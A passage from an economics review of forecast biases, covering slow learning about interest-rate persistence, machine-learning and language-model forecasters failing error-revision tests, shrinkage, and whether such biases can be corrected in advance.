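A forecaster who reasons without mistakes can therefore appear to underreact for almost 40 years. This result does not depend much on the forecaster's starting beliefs. The coefficients are also positive, at 0.34, 0.45 and 0.74, if the forecaster starts with roughly the beliefs that the main version reaches by 2019. Some of the apparent underreaction seems to come from the unusual path of interest rates.

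Other results depend more on the forecaster's initial beliefs. Professional forecasts four quarters ahead were 0.70 percentage points too high on average. The imaginary forecaster's were 0.51 points too high with the chosen beliefs and 0.35 points too high with the vague ones, though the 0.35 is not statistically significant. The vague beliefs also fit bond yields much worse, although the forecasts they produced were about as accurate.

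### Initial beliefs decide the sign

Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 interest-rate histories for each of three cases to see how initial beliefs matter when the truth is known. Each history was as long as the actual record from 1951 to 2019.

| Initial beliefs about persistence | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too low | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
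| Too high | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.53 |

In these simulations, the sign depends on whether the forecaster initially underestimates or overestimates persistence, and it doesn't change with the horizon. Forecasters whose initial estimates of persistence were too low were still well below the true value after nearly 70 years. They learned slowly partly because they could attribute unexpectedly persistent rates either to a more persistent temporary part or to larger permanent shocks. When Farmer and colleagues removed the permanent part, learning was much faster but still took decades.

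The imaginary forecaster cannot remove the pattern by studying past errors, because correct updating already takes them into account. At each date, the forecaster expects future errors to show no pattern. A researcher with data up to 2019 finds one because the data include outcomes the forecaster had not yet seen when making the forecasts.

Growth forecasts come closer to the claimed horizon effect. Farmer and colleagues took the annual forecasts that the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) made between 1976 and 2019 and compared them with the forecasts of another imaginary forecaster, who has to learn how much of each change in output is permanent.

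| Years ahead | CBO coefficient | Imaginary forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −1.63 | −0.78 |
| 5 | −1.46 | −1.22 |

The CBO's coefficients are significant only at four and five years, where they indicate strong overreaction. A coefficient of −1 means a revision was entirely unwarranted, and one below −1 means growth tended to move in the direction opposite to the revision.

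A mistaken belief that recessions are temporary can produce such figures. Suppose output falls by 4% and a forecaster expects half of the loss to be recovered evenly over four years. The forecaster raises predicted growth by about 0.5 points a year. If the whole loss is permanent, growth does not rise, so each forecast is too high by the amount it was raised and the coefficient is −1. The forecaster underestimated how much of the loss would last, which is an underreaction in the forecast of output but an overreaction in the forecast of growth. This resembles what happened after the 2008 recession, when the CBO predicted unusually fast growth that never came.

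The imaginary forecaster matches the CBO closely at one year and roughly at five, but poorly at two, three and four. It overestimates growth two years ahead by 1.65 points on average, while the CBO overestimates it by 0.27 points. There are only about 40 annual forecasts at each horizon. Farmer and colleagues also chose the initial beliefs to fit the results, as before, so the match at five years is not a successful prediction.

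Their theory also doesn't explain why individual forecasts respond more strongly than the consensus forecast. For Treasury bills, the pooled individual coefficients were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.29, all well below the consensus coefficients. Farmer and colleagues suggest combining slow learning with diagnostic expectations to explain individual overreaction.

Uncertainty about the process may also affect stock analysts. In *Reading the tea leaves*, Linnainmaa, Torous and Yae propose that analysts choose forecasts that will not be badly wrong if their model of a company's earnings is mistaken. They estimate that this explains about 60% of the tendency of analysts' errors to repeat from one forecast to the next. But the estimate does not cover the difference between near and distant forecasts.

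### Algorithms that fail the same test

If forecasters failed the error-revision test only because of human psychology, a computer program should pass it. Frank, Gao and Yang checked this in the November 2025 version of *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, using forecasts of annual earnings per share between 1986 and 2019.

They used three standard methods. Ridge regression is a linear regression that pulls its coefficients towards zero. Gradient boosting and random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees. The programs received financial ratios, the latest earnings, economic data and the analysts' consensus forecast.

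| Forecaster | Coefficient, 1 year | Squared error, 1 year | Coefficient, 2 years | Squared error, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.114 | 0.96 | −0.003 | 1.99 |
| Ridge regression | 0.006 | 0.92 | −0.606 | 4.01 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | 0.90 | −0.233 | 2.09 |
| Random forests | 0.044 | 0.89 | −0.237 | 2.08 |

The programs show little bias one year ahead and strong overreaction two years ahead. The analysts' coefficient also falls with the horizon, but only to zero. Since the programs have no emotions or reputations, a negative coefficient at a long horizon is not enough to show that a forecaster has a psychological bias.

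The programs did not necessarily forecast rationally. All three were less accurate than the analysts two years ahead, and ridge regression's squared error was about twice the analysts'. When Frank and colleagues gave ridge regression fewer inputs, its two-year coefficient changed from −0.606 to −0.190, so much of its apparent overreaction depended on the choice of inputs.

The almost perfect one-year result for ridge regression is also partly misleading. A one-year revision is the new one-year forecast minus the two-year forecast made the year before, and ridge regression's two-year forecasts were very inaccurate. Noise in the old forecast makes revisions larger without affecting the new forecast's error, which pulls the coefficient towards zero. The standard deviation of ridge regression's revisions was 1.46, compared with 0.78 for the analysts' revisions.

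### What shrinkage does

Frank and colleagues attribute the failures to shrinkage, the practice of deliberately making estimates smaller. Suppose a forecaster estimates from a small sample that earnings rise by 50 cents for each one-dollar rise in some indicator. Part of that estimate is luck, so using 40 cents instead may give more accurate forecasts on new data, even though estimates shrunk this way are too low on average.

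In their model, a company's true earning power follows an AR(1) process with persistence ρ and variance V. The forecaster sees a signal of it that contains noise with variance N, and predicts next year's earnings by multiplying the latest signal by

weight = ρ × V / (V + N + λ)

where λ is the amount of shrinkage. If the noise does not carry over from one year to the next, the error-revision coefficient is

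[(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ²N] / [(1 − ρ²)V + (1 + ρ²)N]

Shrinkage raises the coefficient because it makes the forecaster respond less to news, while noise lowers it. With ρ = 0.8 and V = N = 1, the coefficient is −0.32 without shrinkage, −0.23 when λ is 0.5, and +0.22 when λ is 3.

The formula doesn't predict a change of sign between horizons. In the model, the weight for a two-year forecast is ρ times the weight for a one-year forecast, so revisions and predictable errors shrink by the same factor and the coefficient is the same at both horizons. Shrinkage works against the change of sign, which Frank and colleagues explain by adding that distant forecasts contain more noise, as de Silva and Thesmar found.

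### Is the forecaster in the model rational?

A forecaster who uses information correctly should have a coefficient of zero. The coefficient without shrinkage is −0.32 because the forecaster in the model ignores every signal except the latest.

Suppose the signal has been at zero for years and then rises to 2. The forecaster in the model multiplies 2 by 0.4 and predicts 0.8. But the long run of zeros suggests that part of the rise is noise, and the best forecast is 0.6. The forecaster has raised the forecast too much, which is overreaction in the ordinary sense.

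Avoiding this mistake doesn't require much memory. With the same numbers, a forecaster who remembers only the previous estimate of earning power can combine it with the new signal:

new estimate = 0.5 × previous estimate + 0.375 × signal

Multiplying the result by 0.8 gives the best forecast of next year's earning power based on the whole history. The table compares this forecaster with the ones in the model.

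| Forecaster | Weight on latest signal | Error-revision coefficient | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest signal, no shrinkage | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| Latest signal, λ = 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Latest signal, λ = 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Whole history | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |

The forecaster who uses the whole history is the most accurate and passes the test, so the model does not show that optimal forecasts fail it. Shrinkage doesn't help in the model because the formula assumes the forecaster already knows the persistence and the variances. Shrinkage is useful when people have to estimate these from limited data.

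A forecaster who estimates them and shrinks the estimates by the right amount could still make errors that look predictable in hindsight, as in the example of uncertain persistence. But if the forecaster has a realistic view of how companies differ, the errors should largely cancel across thousands of companies.

### Changing the amount of shrinkage

The best evidence for the effect of shrinkage comes from an experiment in which Frank and colleagues varied the learning rate in gradient boosting while keeping the data the same. Gradient boosting builds its forecast in steps, each of which corrects some of the remaining error. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and a lower rate means more shrinkage.

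| Learning rate | Coefficient, 1 year | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (most shrinkage) | 0.675 | 2.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | −0.012 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 (least shrinkage) | −0.040 | 0.95 |

The coefficient falls steadily as shrinkage decreases. The version with a learning rate of 0.3 passes the test, but its squared error is about 2% higher than that of the most accurate version, which fails. The failure matters little in practice, because adding 5.8% to each revision would reduce the most accurate version's squared error by only about 0.3%, even if someone had known the coefficient in advance.

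This experiment shows that heavy shrinkage causes underreaction in one-year forecasts, the only horizon it covers. It doesn't explain the overreaction in forecasts two years ahead, since more shrinkage would make their coefficient less negative.

Frank and colleagues also compared companies whose signals probably differ in how noisy they are. For companies younger than average, the one-year coefficient was 0.049 among analysts and 0.026 for gradient boosting, compared with 0.139 and 0.069 for older companies. Coefficients were also lower for companies that spend heavily on research. They argue that psychological biases would affect all companies equally, but the experiments on signal strength found that people overreact more to weak evidence. The comparison therefore supports a role for noisy signals but doesn't show whether analysts handle them rationally.

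### Analysts with technical training

Frank and colleagues then looked for signs that analysts had adopted these methods. The free software library scikit-learn made the methods easy to use from about 2012. Using LinkedIn profiles and regulatory records, they identified 173 analysts with degrees in subjects such as statistics, computer science and engineering, and 685 with other backgrounds. They expected the first group to adopt the methods sooner.

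| Analysts | Coefficient before 2013 | Coefficient after 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical training | 0.020 | −0.147 | −0.167 |
| Other backgrounds | 0.107 | −0.014 | −0.121 |

Only the technically trained analysts clearly overreacted after 2013, but the coefficient fell in both groups, by amounts that differ by only 0.046. If the four estimates are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data do not show that technical training made the change larger.

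The direction is also puzzling because the programs' one-year coefficients were slightly positive, so analysts who copied them should have moved towards zero, not to −0.147. The researchers did not know which analysts used machine learning. They also selected analysts who were still issuing forecasts in 2018, and those who stay in the profession for years may differ from those who leave.

### Language models in the forecasting experiment

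In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the task of Afrouzi and colleagues to large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The persistence implied by the models' forecasts was close to the truth one period ahead but significantly too high five periods ahead, especially when the true persistence was low.

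These results roughly match the weaker claim about horizons, but converting five-period responses to per-period persistence exaggerates the difference between horizons, as it does for human participants. Smaller models overreacted even one period ahead. Telling the large models that the series was an AR(1) process made their one-period forecasts worse.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found one-period overreaction in another model, Qwen3-32B, at every level of persistence. The coefficient ranged from −0.46 when the true persistence was zero to −0.26 when it was one. Asking the model to act as a rational investor hardly changed the overreaction, and explicitly warning it against projecting recent trends partly reduced it.

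Gao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to overreact from financial journalism, analysts' reports and investor forums. If so, its overreaction is copied from people and provides little evidence about whether the human tendency is rational.

They then trained the model on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts. On new series, its coefficients were between −0.07 and −0.03, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Having only 40 past values to learn from therefore did not make overreaction unavoidable. The trained model had an advantage over human participants because it had seen many series of the same kind. But the simple regression that Afrouzi and colleagues ran lacked that advantage and still came close to the true persistence.

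## Are the biases stable enough to correct forecasts in advance?

Most of the coefficients reported so far come from regressions on a complete record of forecasts and outcomes. Someone correcting a forecast today has only the outcomes already known, and must assume that the bias will stay the same.

A correction can therefore make forecasts worse even if the bias was real. Suppose the true error-revision coefficient is b, and a user adds b̂ times the revision to each forecast, where b̂ is an estimate from past data. Then

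error before correction = b × revision + unpredictable part

error after correction = (b − b̂) × revision + unpredictable part

The correction reduces the average squared error only if the estimated coefficient b̂ lies between zero and twice the true coefficient b. If the true coefficient is 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 reduces the error, but an estimate of 0.5 increases it. An estimate that was exactly right for the past also increases the error if the coefficient has since changed sign.

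### Correcting forecasts up to a year ahead

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that forecast errors are evidence against rational forecasting only if someone could have predicted them at the time. At each survey date, they estimate the bias from past forecasts whose outcomes are already known and use it to adjust the new forecast. Once the new outcome is known, they compare the squared errors of the original and adjusted forecasts.

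For example, suppose past data give a coefficient of 0.4 and the consensus growth forecast rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. The adjusted forecast is 2.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.7%. If growth turns out to be 2.8%, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01. A single improvement could be luck, so the test adds up the squared errors over decades.

Eva and Winkler applied this to US consensus forecasts three quarters ahead, using the first 40 quarters only for estimation. The table shows how much the correction reduced the sum of squared errors in the later quarters. The hindsight column uses a single coefficient estimated from the whole record.

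| Forecast | Reduction with hindsight | Reduction in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| GDP price inflation | 3.4% | −2.3% |
| Real GDP | −0.5% | −11.9% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.3% | −25.1% |
| Industrial production | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Housing starts | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| Federal funds rate | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 2.5% | −0.1% |

The correction made forecasts less accurate for nine of the 12 economic variables that were not interest rates. Some of the improvements were also inconsistent over time. Most of the gain for consumer prices came in 2021 and 2022, when forecasts were slow to follow the surge in inflation, and the correction would have made forecasts less accurate between 2007 and 2020. The correction failed badly for GDP during the pandemic. Forecasters cut their predictions, the correction cut them further, and the economy then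 recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied.

Eva and Winkler's corrections generally did no better when each estimate used only the latest 40 quarters instead of all past data. Recent data could be a better guide if biases change over time, but the smaller samples made the estimates noisier. Results were similar at shorter horizons, though errors for the current quarter were somewhat more predictable.

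Forecasters may be biased even if a correction fails to improve their forecasts. Eva and Winkler acknowledge that their test is less likely to detect a stable bias than a regression on the whole record. But a bias too small or too changeable to exploit makes little practical difference to someone who wants better forecasts.

Revisions can also fail to predict errors because they mix responses with opposite biases. Taipliadis found that stock analysts' overall revisions to revenue forecasts predicted their errors poorly in advance. The revisions predicted errors well when split into responses to public news, responses to private news and corrections of earlier disagreements with the consensus. Someone could therefore use much of the bias to correct forecasts, but only if they could separate the three parts.

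Individual forecasts can be corrected more simply. Eva and Winkler predicted each person's error from the gap between that person's earlier forecast and the consensus. People who had been more optimistic than others tended to remain too optimistic. Correcting for this reduced squared errors for all 23 variables, by between 1.3% for unemployment and 20.6% for state and local government spending, and the gains built up steadily over time.

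Near-term inflation forecasts are an exception. In *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* (2026), Alves, Areosa and Carvalho model the rigidity of forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They report that, in a test run as if in real time, their improved nowcasts, or estimates of current conditions, had a mean squared error 50% below that of the survey average. A nowcast can gain a lot from replacing out-of-date answers, so the result does not imply a similar gain for forecasts of next year. But it shows that a correction based on a model of how forecasters update can work even when adjusting by a fixed multiple of the revision does not.

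### Correcting forecasts several years ahead

Eva and Winkler's data stop at one year. Halperin and Mazlish ran a similar test on their international consensus forecasts, correcting for over-extremity as well as for the response to news:

corrected forecast = forecast + b × revision + c × previous forecast

Because the terms are standardised, a negative c pulls the forecast towards its historical average.

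| Years ahead | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (current year) | 2.1% |
| 1 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 16.1% |
| 4 | 16.0% |
| 5 | 16.1% |
| 6–10 (average) | 22.4% |

For the current year, the corrected forecasts were at first less accurate than the originals and by the end only slightly more accurate, which is consistent with Eva and Winkler's results. At six to ten years, the cumulative gain in accuracy never fell below 20%. The estimated coefficients at both horizons never changed sign, except that the current-year revision coefficient was briefly negative at the start.

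But forecasters at the time might not have been able to make the long-range corrections. Someone correcting a six-to-ten-year forecast in 2008 could have learned only from forecasts made by 1997, because the outcomes of later ones were not yet fully known. Halperin and Mazlish estimated each correction from data before the forecast, but they do not state whether they left out earlier forecasts whose outcomes were not yet fully known. If they kept them, the correction for 2008 would use outcomes up to 2017, including the effects of a recession that had barely begun in 2008.

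A strict test would have little data to use, because even at the end of 2009 there were only three non-overlapping five-year outcomes. The delay matters less at horizons of two or three years, so this objection applies less to the gains there.

The reported gains at two to five years also seem too large for the coefficients. If the two predictors are unrelated, the full-sample coefficients together account for only 2–4% of the variation in errors at those horizons, but the reported gains are 16–18%. At six to ten years, the coefficients account for about 24%, close to the reported gain.

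The standardisation might explain the difference, because it sometimes used only five earlier forecasts. If those five were nearly identical, a slightly different sixth forecast would look extreme, and a correction that moves extreme values toward the average would score well. Repeating the test in percentage points would show how much of the gain remains. For now, the evidence supports the direction of the long-range correction better than its size.

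### When the coefficients change

Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, tested whether individual biases stay constant. They regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions separately for each of 24 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts of GDP price inflation between 1969 and 2014. When they held each person's constant and slope fixed for the whole period, 14 people showed no significant bias, five overreacted, two underreacted, and three had only a nonzero average error.

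Frydman and Stillwagon then let the constant and the slope change at dates estimated from the data. They found at least one structural break for each of the 24 forecasters. The constant changed for 23 and the slope for 15, so average optimism or pessimism shifted for more forecasters than the response to revisions did. The dates and directions of the changes differed widely between forecasters.

The number of breaks found depends on the method. A more common procedure, which requires the constant and the slope to change together, found breaks for only 13 forecasters. Some forecasters had little more than 50 observations, and searching over many possible dates can make a run of unusual errors look like a lasting change.

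A regression that ignores a shift in the average error can even get the sign of the error-revision coefficient wrong. Suppose inflation keeps coming in above forecasts in one decade, so that revisions and errors both average +0.5 points, and below forecasts in the next, so that both average −0.5. Within each decade, revisions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the coefficient is −0.3, which indicates overreaction. A single regression on both decades gives a coefficient of +0.35, which looks like underreaction.

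Stillwagon (2026) found something similar in *Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors*, which covers the same inflation measure from 1969 to 2016. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting and structural change, individual forecasters overreacted in every period once Stillwagon allowed for breaks. The consensus significantly underreacted only after 1999. Before then, its average error shifted over time, but its revisions did not reliably predict its errors.

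Frydman and Tabor (2025) date the consensus underreaction in US inflation forecasts quite differently. They estimate a coefficient of 1.12 for the 1970s and 0.07 for 1980 to 2019, according to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post about their working paper. When they estimated the break dates from the data, the coefficient was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. Eva and Winkler's results fit this dating better, since most of the hindsight gain for GDP price inflation came from a short period around 1975.

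Both studies reject a constant coefficient for the consensus. Allowing for breaks weakens the case for permanent near-term underreaction in the consensus, while Stillwagon's results strengthen the case for overreaction by individual forecasters. But if researchers cannot agree decades later on when forecasts underreacted, a user has little chance of knowing whether they are underreacting now. These studies cover forecasts up to a year ahead, so they do not show whether long-run overreaction is equally unstable.

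A bias that depends on something observable would be easier to correct than one that changes at unpredictable dates. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2025), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, found that the bias in the European Central Bank's (ECB) inflation forecasts depends on the level of inflation at the time of the forecast. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant average bias at any single horizon between 1999 and 2023. But when inflation was above about 1.8%, the forecasts were too low by 0.10 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.37 points four quarters ahead. When inflation was lower, they tended to be slightly too high, but not significantly so.

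The ECB apparently underreacted to high current inflation, expecting it to return to target sooner than it did. Errors in its assumptions about oil prices, interest rates and exchange rates did not fully explain the bias. Granziera and colleagues suggest that the bank may have published low forecasts to influence what the public expected.

A user could raise the ECB's forecast when inflation is above 1.8%, but nobody has shown that this would have worked in advance. Granziera and colleagues derived the threshold from the whole record, and the bias was no longer significant when they set it at 1.85% or 1.9%. They also left out the largest errors, most of them from crises. That helps to isolate the bias in ordinary times, but a user cannot know beforehand which forecasts will cover a crisis.

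### What a user of forecasts can do

The evidence for shrinking forecasts towards their historical average is strongest for consensus forecasts of growth or inflation at least two years ahead that are unusually high or low for the country. Suppose a country's six-to-ten-year growth forecast is usually 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and was 2.8% in each of the last two surveys. If forecast errors are typically 0.5 points, Halperin and Mazlish's over-extremity coefficient of −0.44 implies lowering the forecast by 0.22 points, to 2.58%.

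Because the size of the bias is uncertain, a smaller correction is safer. The full correction helps only if the true coefficient is more than half the estimate. Half the correction, which gives 2.69%, helps if the true coefficient is more than a quarter of the estimate.

Shrinking forecasts towards their historical average also helps only if that average is still relevant. During the long fall in US interest rates, new forecasts were usually too high and past ones were mostly higher still, so shrinking new forecasts towards the average of past ones would have increased the error. Shrinking also barely changes a forecast that is already close to its usual level. The *Dispatch* reports that Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, underpredicted 2025 inflation at every horizon, and by more at longer horizons. The newsletter attributes this to the bank's models pulling inflation back to the 2% target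 too quickly, and moving the forecasts closer to 2% would not have corrected that.

The evidence does not support enlarging near-term revisions as a general rule. Doing so reduced the accuracy of most of the US economic forecasts that Eva and Winkler tested. Halperin and Mazlish found a small gain for the current year, but their correction also made overly extreme forecasts less extreme. Someone with access to individual forecasts would do better to move each one towards the consensus.

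Short-term interest rates are the main exception. Enlarging revisions to forecasts of the federal funds rate, at which US banks lend to each other overnight, reduced squared errors by 20%, and the gain grew through almost the whole record. Eva and Winkler attribute this gain mainly to forecasters persistently failing to foresee the long fall in rates. However, adjusting for the average past error alone reduced squared errors by only 6%, so the revisions seem to have contained further information. Enlarging revisions to forecasts of the ten-year Treasury yield did not reduce errors. Adjusting those forecasts for the average past error cut squared errors by about 30%, but this gain depended on rates continuing to fall.
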